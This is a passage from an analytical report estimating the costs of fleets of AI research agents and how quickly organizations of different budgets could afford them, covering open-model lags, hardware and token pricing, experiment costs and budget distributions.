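Epoch AI suggests that open models plausibly do worse on private tests because their developers tune them to public benchmarks. CAISI's results are consistent with this. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which includes private tests.

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern in software. It scored 75% on the public SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but scored only 61% on PortBench, so the private test may just suit GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.8 on PortBench,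 although Z.ai had described the two models as close in coding ability.

Old benchmarks also hide gaps between models. GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 all scored between 95% and 100% on the three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to judge all historical models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

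Even current indexes differ on whether K3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had passed Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. But K3.1 Pro only matches Fable 5.1 in Raschka's comparison, and Stewart reports that Epoch AI gives Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

Long tasks are the closest thing to research in these tests, and open models do worse on them. UK AISI's longest published example is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the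 attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

UK AISI considers this weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Only a weakness in planning would carry over to AI research. By contrast, Mozilla's fit puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on task length. In that fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a fitted trend isn't reliable that far ahead.

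All these figures compare open models with closed models that evaluators could test, and most of the closed models were already on sale. Epoch AI warns that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The full lag therefore also includes the time laboratories had the capability before outsiders could test it. For research agents, a lag of 6 to 8 months after the closed model goes on sale looks more realistic than the 2 to 4 months in the most favorable estimates.

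### Models that run on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models running on a single consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. It based this on GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, Artificial Analysis's index, and LMArena, where people vote on pairs of answers. It concluded that frontier capabilities would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year.

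That finding is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI's list of its work on open models shows no later update. It is also less relevant to a fleet than it may seem, because the four measures use mostly short questions, on which small models do best. The open models with the shortest lags in 2026, such as Kimi K3, are far too large for one card, but an organization that can rent data-center chips or pay a host by the token doesn't have to wait for a version that fits on a desktop.

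### A costly skill reaches an open model

Cybersecurity has the best-documented case of a scarce ability spreading. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an independent test supports their main conclusion.

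For that test, Epoch AI set GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled environment. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model succeeded against all six on its own, for about $1,000 of computing each. Attacks like these used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a restricted model.

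The full cost was much higher than the $1,000. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, or about $17,000 per version. It also spent about $100,000 on similar but unsuccessful attacks against Google's Chrome. Organizations that download a capable research model will probably face similar setup costs before their agents do anything useful.

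GLM-5.3 came between four and five months after Mythos Preview, but Barry's index gives a lag of six to seven months. Both figures can be right, because an open model can have a skill before it matches the closed model's level.

### What could lengthen the lag

Restricted release is already normal for the strongest hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using theirs. Laboratories could restrict a model that automates AI research in the same way and reject applicants who compete with them. But one laboratory's restriction has little effect if a rival sells an equivalent model. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, and GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy from April 23, scored 78%, a difference well within the margin of error.

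A greater risk to outsiders is that every leading laboratory keeps its research model in-house. Selling an automated researcher would help customers build competing models, so a laboratory has a commercial reason not to sell one, whatever it thinks about safety. Epoch AI's database already lists one specialized research system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased. If nobody sold such a model, outsiders would have to wait for an open one. The developers of that open model would have no comparable closed model to learn from, even without the new restrictions on distillation.

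Developers might also stop releasing open models. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, selling access without publishing the weights. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, did the same with Muse Spark. By Raschka's figures, Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If all Chinese developers closed their models, relying on the best American open model would therefore add roughly 111 days.

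Developers that publish their weights have so far held them back only briefly. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing it. It also deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). An open model can therefore match a closed one on a general index and still lack a particular skill. Developers seem less likely to remove research skills, because these overlap with the coding ability that customers pay for.

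Governments could also ban the release of open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would mostly affect later models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It would still make law-abiding universities and companies wait longer for the capability, and they probably make up most of the organizations able to pay for a fleet.

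### Three values for the access lag

The low value assumes that a leading laboratory sells the model on normal terms after three months of testing and internal use, a little less than the minimum for o3. The middle value assumes that the laboratories keep the model to themselves or refuse most buyers, and that an open model arrives six months after the restricted model would normally have gone on sale.

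In the high case, the internal head start is six months, which is a guess. The open model takes another eight months to catch up, the same lag V4 Pro had on CAISI's tests, plus four more because Chinese developers have stopped publishing weights.

| Case | Internal head start | Further wait for an open model | Access lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 months | None | 3 months |
| Middle | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
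| High | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

On the middle decline path, the organization with $5 million a year can afford the example fleet 13 months after access begins. With an access lag of 3, 9 or 18 months, that is 16, 22 or 31 months after the internal date.

The two longer totals are probably too pessimistic because they use the same $10 starting price in every case, and models that arrive later usually start at a lower price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out about four months later. That is a 2.5-fold fall, or about 13-fold a year, though the estimate is based on a single pair of models.

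If the price fell 13-fold a year from the date the model would normally have gone on sale, even while nobody could buy it, the organization in the middle case would get its fleet after 16 months, the same as in the low case, because it couldn't have afforded the fleet sooner even with earlier access. The true figure is probably between 16 and 22 months, because some of the early fall in price comes from competition, which can't begin until somebody sells. A longer access lag therefore delays rich organizations most.

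## What a fleet of research agents costs

The examples so far use a price of $10 an hour for a capable research agent when outsiders first get access to it. An analyst can estimate a more realistic starting price from the chips the agents run on or from the tokens they use. The two estimates can differ more than tenfold, and both leave out the agents' experiments, which may cost more than the agents do.

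A fleet of 10,000 agents, ten times the size of the earlier example, would run for 87.6 million agent-hours if every agent ran continuously for a year.

### Pricing the fleet from hardware

The hardware calculation starts with the number of agents that one chip can serve (a). It also needs the rent per chip-hour (r) and the share of the rented capacity that does useful work (u). For a fleet of N agents,

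annual cost = (N / a) × r × 8,760 / u

NVIDIA lists the AgentPerf results given earlier for DeepSeek V4 Pro as 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. At those rates, 10,000 agents need 174 GB300s or about 7,100 H200s. The rents below are round assumptions because actual rents depend on the supplier and contract length.

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10,000 agents | 174 | 7,143 |
| Assumed rent per chip-hour | $5 | $3 |
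| Cost per agent-hour at full use | $0.09 | $2.14 |
| Annual cost at full use | $7.6 million | $188 million |
| Annual cost at 70% use | $10.9 million | $268 million |

An organization that has to rent GB300s in whole racks of 72 needs three racks, which raises the cost from $7.6 million to $9.5 million. The H200 column probably overstates the cost of older chips because of the difference in tuning mentioned earlier.

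A separate test supports the GB300 figure to within roughly a factor of two. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a B300 server with eight chips ran 384 coding sessions at once, or 48 per chip. Those sessions carried much more text than AgentPerf's, which makes them harder to serve. However, the test kept the original timing of the requests, so some sessions may have been idle at any given moment.

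Artificial Analysis keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test. Research agents spend more time waiting for experiments, so a chip could serve more of them if the server can store their sessions while they wait.

The amount of work done in an agent-hour also depends on how fast the agent runs. NVIDIA's figures are for a target of 30 output tokens a second. An agent running at 180 tokens a second could do several times as much in an hour, but it would take up much more of a chip.

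### Pricing the same fleet from tokens

The simplest way to estimate an agent's token cost is to multiply its output speed by the list price. At 30 tokens a second, an agent writes 108,000 tokens an hour, which costs $1.08 at GPT-6 Sol's rate of $10 per million. This estimate leaves out input tokens, which the provider charges for at every turn, and assumes that the agent never stops writing.

Counting turns works better. The coding turn priced earlier costs 1.4 cents at Sol's rates, and its 500-token reply takes about 17 seconds to write. Waiting for the first token and running the tools add a few more seconds, so the agent completes a turn every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. That comes to $2.52 per agent-hour and $221 million a year for the fleet.

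Shorter replies make an agent more expensive per hour, because it sends its history to the server more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median reply of about 150 tokens, with 5% of replies longer than about 2,000, so an average of 500 is a guess. If every reply had 150 tokens, a turn would take about 8 seconds and cost 1.05 cents, so the agent would take 450 turns an hour and cost $4.73.

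Longer sessions also cost more. Quilici and colleagues recorded medians of 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens per turn. A turn of that size costs about 3 cents at Sol's rates if the server reuses 95% of the input. Output accounts for only a seventh of that, so an estimate based on output tokens alone would miss most of the cost.

Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, provided a real bill to compare with these estimates. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of running 100 coding agents for 30 days at $1.3 million, or an estimated $300,000 without the faster, more expensive mode he used. The $1.3 million was the actual bill, for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*.

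If all 100 agents ran nonstop, they ran for a total of 72,000 hours, at $18 an hour per agent in the fast mode or $4.17 without it. Each agent would have made 106 requests an hour, averaging 79,000 tokens per request. At Sol's rates, with 95% of the input cached and a 500-token reply, this would cost about $3 an hour. The turn-counting method's estimate is fairly close to the $4.17 cost without the fast mode. Steinberger may have used a more expensive model, and he had little reason to economize because OpenAI paid the bill.

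### Why the token price is so much higher

The hardware calculation gives 9 cents per agent-hour on GB300s, and the token calculation gives $2.52. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is for V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and the second is for Sol, OpenAI's closed model. But if a host charged a third of Sol's rates for V4 Pro, its customers would still pay 84 cents per agent-hour, about nine times the hardware cost.

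Profit can explain some of that, and so can older chips, since an H200 costs $2.14 per agent-hour in the table. A provider with unpredictable demand also can't run as close to capacity all day as a system does in the AgentPerf test.

The hardware figure is therefore a minimum, and the token price is a better estimate for most organizations. A 10,000-agent fleet could be an exception because it can keep several racks busy by itself. If it used 70% of its chips' capacity, it would cost about 12 cents per agent-hour, plus the wages of the engineers who run the system. An organization with that much steady work would have good reason to rent chips and run an open-weight model itself.

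### How many agents the world's chips could run

A strong model needs far more hardware per agent than V4 Pro does. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run.

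The number of agents depends mostly on the model. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, 30 to 170 million across the leading models, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour human week, so 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as about 8 billion full-time workers, though not necessarily as well or as fast.

These are estimates of capacity, not forecasts. They count every chip as if it ran agents, although companies will use many of them for training and experiments. Delays in building data centers could also leave some chips unused for a while.

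The estimates also give a rough cost for running a strong model, Fable 5. If Li and Bye's figure for V4 Pro is close to AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would run on about 33 million GB300-equivalents. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents, or one or two per chip. A fleet of 10,000 Fable 5 agents would then need roughly 5,500 to 11,000 GB300s, compared with 174 for V4 Pro. At $5 per chip-hour, the hardware alone would cost $2.75 to $5.50 per agent-hour.

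Even so, a chip shortage alone would not limit such fleets to a few companies. A fifth of the low estimate for Fable 5 is 6 million agents, enough for 600 fleets of 10,000.

### A new capability level at $50 an hour

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company reached its goal of an automated research intern in September and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until someone sells such a model, any cost estimate has to assume its price.

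A reasonable price estimate is $50 per agent-hour. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current API prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents would run for a total of 53 to 105 billion hours a year, so revenue would be about $50 per agent-hour, assuming that the low ends of the two ranges correspond and the high ends do too.

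Estimating the cost from the number of turns gives a lower figure. Claude Fable 5.1's rates are five times those of GPT-6 Sol for both input and output. With the same discount for cached input and the same 180 turns an hour, an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 would cost about $13 an hour in short sessions and $27 in long ones.

OpenAI's use of coding agents supports a higher price. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Willison reads the company's chart as showing almost nothing in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

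OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 agent-hours. Half the researchers spend at least $600 a day, and a tenth spend at least $7,000. Even if everyone spent the least that fits those two facts, the average would be

0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940 a day

and the price would be about $38 per agent-hour. The true average is probably higher, because some people in each group will spend more than the minimum. These are list prices, and OpenAI's own cost of serving the models is presumably much lower.

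At $50 an hour per agent, the 10,000-agent fleet costs $4.4 billion a year, about a tenth of what either of the two leading laboratories spends on computing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. Hardly any other organization could afford the fleet in the first year.

The fleet also costs 50 times as much as the earlier example of 1,000 agents at $10 an hour. For any organization that couldn't already afford the smaller fleet, the difference adds 18 months to the crossing time on the middle path and 29 months on the slow one.

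### Experiments and the rest of the bill

Research agents need chips to run experiments as well as to run their models. METR (2026) measured the cost of both in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR started six agent runs from a record of 85.56 seconds, which human contributors had already worked hard to reach. The agents had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

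METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because agents with chips always available ran more experiments than they needed. But experiments can easily cost more than the agents that run them. If an agent has four servers to itself, each with eight chips at $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $64 an hour, which is more than the agent itself costs even at $50 an hour. Giving 10,000 agents the same access would take 320,000 chips and cost $5.6 billion a year.

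The leading laboratories also spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, generating training data, basic research and other development work. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs.

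Those figures do not list agents separately, but a rough calculation suggests that their share at OpenAI is still small. If the research organization had 3,000 people, which is a guess, and each used an average of $940 to $3,000 of inference a day over 250 workdays, their agents would use $0.7 to $2.3 billion of inference a year at list prices. That is between 1% and 5% of the $50 billion computing budget, which also covers serving customers. The share could rise quickly, since the median researcher's spending roughly quadrupled between June and late August.

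OpenAI says computing power already limits research progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's supply of chips had also grown. As agents get cheaper, the company can have more ideas than chips to test them on.

Experiments make the total bill fall much more slowly than the price of inference. Suppose they account for 80% of the bill and their cost stays the same. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper, the new bill is

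0.80 + 0.20 / 13 = 0.815

of the old one, a saving of about 18%. Free inference would save only 20%.

Experiments get cheaper as chips improve. If performance per dollar rises 30% a year, as in the source that Gundlach and colleagues used, the cost of a fixed set of experiments falls by a factor of 1.3 each year. The table shows how many times cheaper the total becomes if inference costs follow the middle path.

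| Experiments' share of the first bill | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13x | 169x | 2,197x |
| 20% | 4.6x | 8.1x | 11x |
| 50% | 2.4x | 3.3x | 4.4x |
| 80% | 1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |

Even if experiments are a small share of the total bill, they greatly lengthen crossing times, because the inference bill falls to almost nothing after a year or two. On the middle path, the organization with $5 million a year can afford the inference for 1,000 agents after 13 months. If experiments made up 80% of the fleet's total bill, and chips were the only source of savings on them, the organization would wait about 16 years.

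The 16 years is not a forecast. Better training methods can make an experiment cheaper even on the same chips, and METR notes that by some measures NanoGPT has become 700 times more efficient since GPT-2. An organization can also choose research that needs less computing, such as making an existing model cheaper to run. But researchers at the leading laboratories have tended to use such savings to run larger experiments. A small organization may soon be able to afford the same agents as a leading laboratory but still be unable to test ideas at the same scale.

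### What an accepted result costs

Cost-of-pass leaves out the cost of checking an agent's work. If every attempt needs a check and the check catches every failure, then on average

cost per accepted result = (attempt + checking) / success rate

If an attempt costs $2, checking it costs $5 and a quarter of attempts succeed, each accepted result costs $28. Making attempts ten times cheaper lowers this only to $20.80, because each check still costs $5. Doubling the success rate to 50% would save more, lowering the cost to $14 at the original prices.

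The $5 for checking each attempt pays for only two minutes of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. If a researcher needed an hour per check, an accepted result would cost $608, and a tenfold fall in inference prices would lower that only to $600.80. Other agents could do some of the checking, and the cost of their share would fall with inference prices. If both the attempt and the check became ten times cheaper, the $28 result would cost $2.80.

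Agents can do more of the checking in some kinds of research than in others. One training run in the NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes, but times vary by chance, so a reliable comparison needs many runs. METR points out that finding the real value of a new method for training the largest models may require millions of dollars of computing. Cheaper agents can propose such methods faster, but testing them still requires that spending.

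METR also found that the agents' apparent progress was often not real. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the training, but the gains disappeared when METR retested the final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR judged that about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

People also have to intervene during the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The formula should count the time spent intervening as part of the attempt, since otherwise it leaves out the cost of the researcher's help. This may be one reason Zhu could not establish whether completed tasks were getting cheaper while token prices fell.

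### Agents' hourly cost compared with people

An agent at $50 an hour costs a third as much as a researcher at $150. Excluding the cost of experiments and checking, it saves money only if it does more than a third as much useful work per hour. Running nonstop for a year, the agent would cost $438,000, more than many researchers earn, but it would work 8,760 hours instead of about 2,000.

Ord calculated each model's hourly cost by taking the longest tasks it completes half the time and dividing its cost for them by the hours a person would need. Even at its most economical, o3 cost $40 an hour, a hundred times as much as the cheapest models. The models' hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks, while a person's hourly cost stays about the same. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's human engineer.

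The reply that disputed Ord's trend also questioned these hourly figures. A model's success rate at its limit depends partly on a few successes with much longer tasks, so the spending cap has to be high enough to pay for those. Ord, however, divides the whole cap by the length of a task at the limit. In METR's data, a typical successful GPT-5 run on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29, far below the cap. The reply estimates that recent leading models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks at the limit of their ability, or $3.60 an hour compared with $120 for Ord's engineer.

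The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models may tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. If half the attempts failed and cost the same as the successes, the figure would double to 6%, still far below human wages. For well-defined software tasks, the reply is the stronger argument.

METR found a different pattern in open-ended research when it compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun. It measured what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become the better value. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work and costs around $2,500. The agents did better than people on small budgets, but people achieved more for the same money once spending passed the horizon, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the model.

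One explanation is that agents find some kinds of improvement easily and other kinds not at all. Once an agent has found the easy ones, running it again doesn't produce the same gain. If that also holds for AI research in general, a fleet of 10,000 agents could produce much less than 10,000 times as much as one agent, and its low hourly cost would matter little. METR's result comes from a single problem, an inefficient setup and very rough estimates of human labor, so a better system might do well at larger budgets.

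Newer models also fall short of human workers in general work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Comparing a model's hourly price with a researcher's wage is therefore of little use until the model can do the researcher's job.

### Common errors and a corrected budget

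The estimate that 10,000 research agents cost $7.6 million a year is based only on the GB300 column, and it changes several times as the analyst corrects it.

| Correction | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on fully used GB300s | $7.6 million |
| Use a strong model at $50 per agent-hour | $4.4 billion |
| Count only the quarter of the time that agents are active | $1.1 billion |
| Add experiments, at 80% of the total bill | $5.5 billion |

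The largest error is to use a cheap model's price for work that only a strong model can do, which makes the fleet look almost 600 times cheaper than it is. Part of that factor arises because the strong model needs more hardware, and part comes from the difference between the cost of hardware and the list price.

Counting idle agents as busy has the opposite effect. A company with 10,000 open sessions may have only 2,500 agents using tokens at any moment while the rest wait for experiments. A buyer who pays by the token owes nothing for the waiting time, but an organization that rents chips pays for them to sit idle unless it runs other work on them.

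Leaving out experiments then makes a $5.5 billion program look like a $1.1 billion one, and the error becomes proportionally larger over time. After a year on the middle path, inference for this fleet would cost $84 million, but the whole program would still cost about $3.5 billion.

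## How many organizations can pay, and when

At $50 per agent-hour, a fleet of 10,000 research agents costs $4.4 billion in its first year, and only a handful of organizations spend that much on AI. As the price falls, the number that can pay grows, depending on how far the cost has dropped and how many organizations have a budget of each size. No public list of such budgets exists, but data on chip ownership and on one large laboratory's customers give a rough idea of how these budgets are distributed.

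### Owning chips, renting them and buying tokens

An organization can buy chips, rent them by the hour or pay for a model by the token. Buying takes the most money up front because the organization needs both the chips and a data center to run them in. Leading chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An organization that pays by the token needs chips only for experiments.

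Even the largest users of AI chips mostly rent them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A list of chip owners would leave out both leading laboratories, so it is a poor guide to how many organizations could run a fleet.

### Who has the chips and the budgets

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

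Chip use is spread more widely. Epoch AI's best guess is that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of them. Google and Meta use many of the others for advertising and recommendations, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of smaller customers.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures show where the chips are but not who uses them, since a company in Brazil or Germany can rent a chip in Texas.

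The largest AI data centers are far beyond a mid-sized budget. The biggest had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record doubles every seven months. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, an organization with $100 million could rent about 4,900 H100s for a year, about a sixtieth of the June 2025 record.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. By early April there were more than 1,000, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Sacra's profile *Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's IPO filing, reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The five largest customers accounted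 for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Corporate research budgets are much larger than these token bills. The 2,000 companies in the European Commission's annual scoreboard of corporate research spent over €1.2 trillion on research in 2023, an average of more than €600 million each. Some drug and car makers spend more than $4.4 billion a year on research. They could afford the fleet today if they gave up most of their own research, but they have no reason to. University groups have far smaller budgets, although some can get chips through government computing programs.

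### A rule for counting budgets

A simple way to join up these scattered points is a power law:

N(B) = N₀ × (B / B₀)^(−a)

Here N(B) is the number of organizations that can spend at least B a year on a fleet, and N₀ is the number that can spend at least some larger amount B₀. The exponent a determines how quickly the count grows as B falls. If a is 1, ten times as many organizations can spend a tenth as much. If a is 0.5, only about three times as many can, and if a is 1.5, about 32 times as many can.

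The estimate starts with five organizations that have $4.4 billion each. The number five comes from the leading developers whose chip use Epoch AI tracks: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. For a budget of $100 million, B₀ is 44 times B, so with a = 1 the count is 5 × 44, or 220 organizations.

An exponent of 1 is a natural first guess because the sizes of American firms follow such a law with an exponent close to 1, as the economist Robert Axtell showed in 2001. Budgets for AI could easily be more unequal than firms are. The evidence above allows three tests, and they use the same rule turned around to give the budget of the organization in place k:

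B(k) = B₀ × (N₀ / k)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the largest budget would be $22 billion. OpenAI's budget is about $50 billion, so the rule underestimates budgets at the top. An exponent of 0.67 would give $49 billion.

Chip ownership gives a similar result. If 220 owners followed the rule with a = 1, the top five would have 38% of the chips. They actually have 71%, which would require a to be about 0.67.

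The Anthropic figures imply an exponent closer to 1, about 0.88, for a curve that starts with 11,900 customers at $100,000 and adds up to $26.1 billion. That curve puts the five largest customers at 27% of revenue, close to the true figure of about 25%. It also implies about 1,600 customers above $1 million, which is plausible given the 1,000 or more in April. But it overestimates the largest customer's share of revenue at 13%, when no customer exceeded 10%.

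| Exponent a | Evidence for it | At least $1 billion | At least $100 million | At least $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Chip ownership | 13 | 62 | 290 |
| 0.88 | Anthropic's customers | 18 | 140 | 1,060 |
| 1 | Sizes of firms | 22 | 220 | 2,200 |
| 1.2 | None here | 30 | 470 | 7,400 |

The tests all suggest an exponent below 1, which would make 220 too high. But the starting count may be too low. Amazon, Microsoft and the largest Chinese internet companies could also spend $4.4 billion if they wanted to, and starting from ten organizations instead of five doubles every number in the table. With a starting count of ten and an exponent of 0.88, 280 organizations could spend $100 million. So 220 is a usable middle figure, but the true number could be a quarter of that or twice that.

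The count is also based on what organizations could pay, which is more than they do pay. The curve fitted to Anthropic's customers implies only about 28 of them spending $100 million or more on all uses of Claude in the year to September. Some of these probably resell it inside their own products. Many companies were already unhappy with smaller bills in June, when Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering a phase of "AI sticker shock". An AI that could do a researcher's job would be easier to justify paying for than a coding assistant, but most of the 220 organizations would still need a reason to do AI research.

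### When the bill reaches $100 million

The bill has to fall 44-fold to reach $100 million, and the natural logarithm of 44 is 3.78. At 13-fold a year the wait is 3.78 / 2.56, or 1.48 years, which is about 18 months. On the path that starts fast and then slows, the equation to solve is

4.32t − 0.69t² = 3.78

which gives t = 1.05 years, or 13 months. The next table does the same for other budgets and adds Zhu's rate for the whole market. The counts use a = 1.

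| Annual budget | Organizations | Fast, then slowing | Middle (13x) | Slow (5x) | Zhu's rate (1.7x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 22 | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months | 35 months |
| $100 million | 220 | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months | 7.4 years |
| $10 million | 2,200 | 26 months | 28 months | 45 months | 12 years |

If costs fell at Zhu's rate, far fewer than 220 organizations could pay within this decade. But costs should fall much faster for a buyer who picks the cheapest model that is good enough.

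All these times start on the day outsiders can first buy access at $50 an hour, so they exclude the access lag. Adding the lag's middle value of 9 months, the middle path takes up to 27 months from the day a leading laboratory first has the capability.

An error in the exponent changes the date as well as the count. If budgets are more unequal, the price has to fall further before 220 organizations can pay:

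| Exponent a | Fast, then slowing | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 23 months | 27 months | 42 months |
| 0.88 | 15 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 15 months | 24 months |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.67 delays the date by 9 to 14 months, about as much as moving from the middle path to the slow one. Most discussions of falling AI prices ignore the spread of budgets, which matters here about as much as the decline factor.

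Budgets also grow while prices fall. According to Sacra, Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Much of that growth came from companies moving from trials to regular use, which can't go on for long. If every budget instead grows by half each year, the wait on the middle path is ln(44) / (ln(13) + ln(1.5)) years, or about 15 months instead of 18. On the slow path, it is 23 months instead of 28.

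Instead of buying tokens, an organization could also run an open-weight model on rented chips. For a model as demanding as Claude Fable 5, the fleet needs 5,500 to 11,000 GB300s, which at $5 an hour and 70% use cost $340 million to $690 million a year. If that cost falls 4.6-fold a year, the rate for open-weight models, it reaches $100 million in 10 to 15 months. The six-month wait for the open model brings the total to 16 to 21 months, about the same as for a token buyer on the middle path.

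### Experiments slow the spread

The 18-month figure covers the cost of running the agents but not the cost of their experiments. The next table keeps the first-year total at $4.4 billion but assigns part of it to experiments. It shows how long the total takes to fall to $100 million if inference costs follow the middle path. In one column, only improvements in chips make experiments cheaper, by a factor of 1.3 a year. In the other, better training methods also help, and the factor is 3 a year, which is a guess.

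| Experiments' share of the first bill | Experiments 1.3x cheaper a year | Experiments 3x cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 5% | 3.1 years | 1.6 years |
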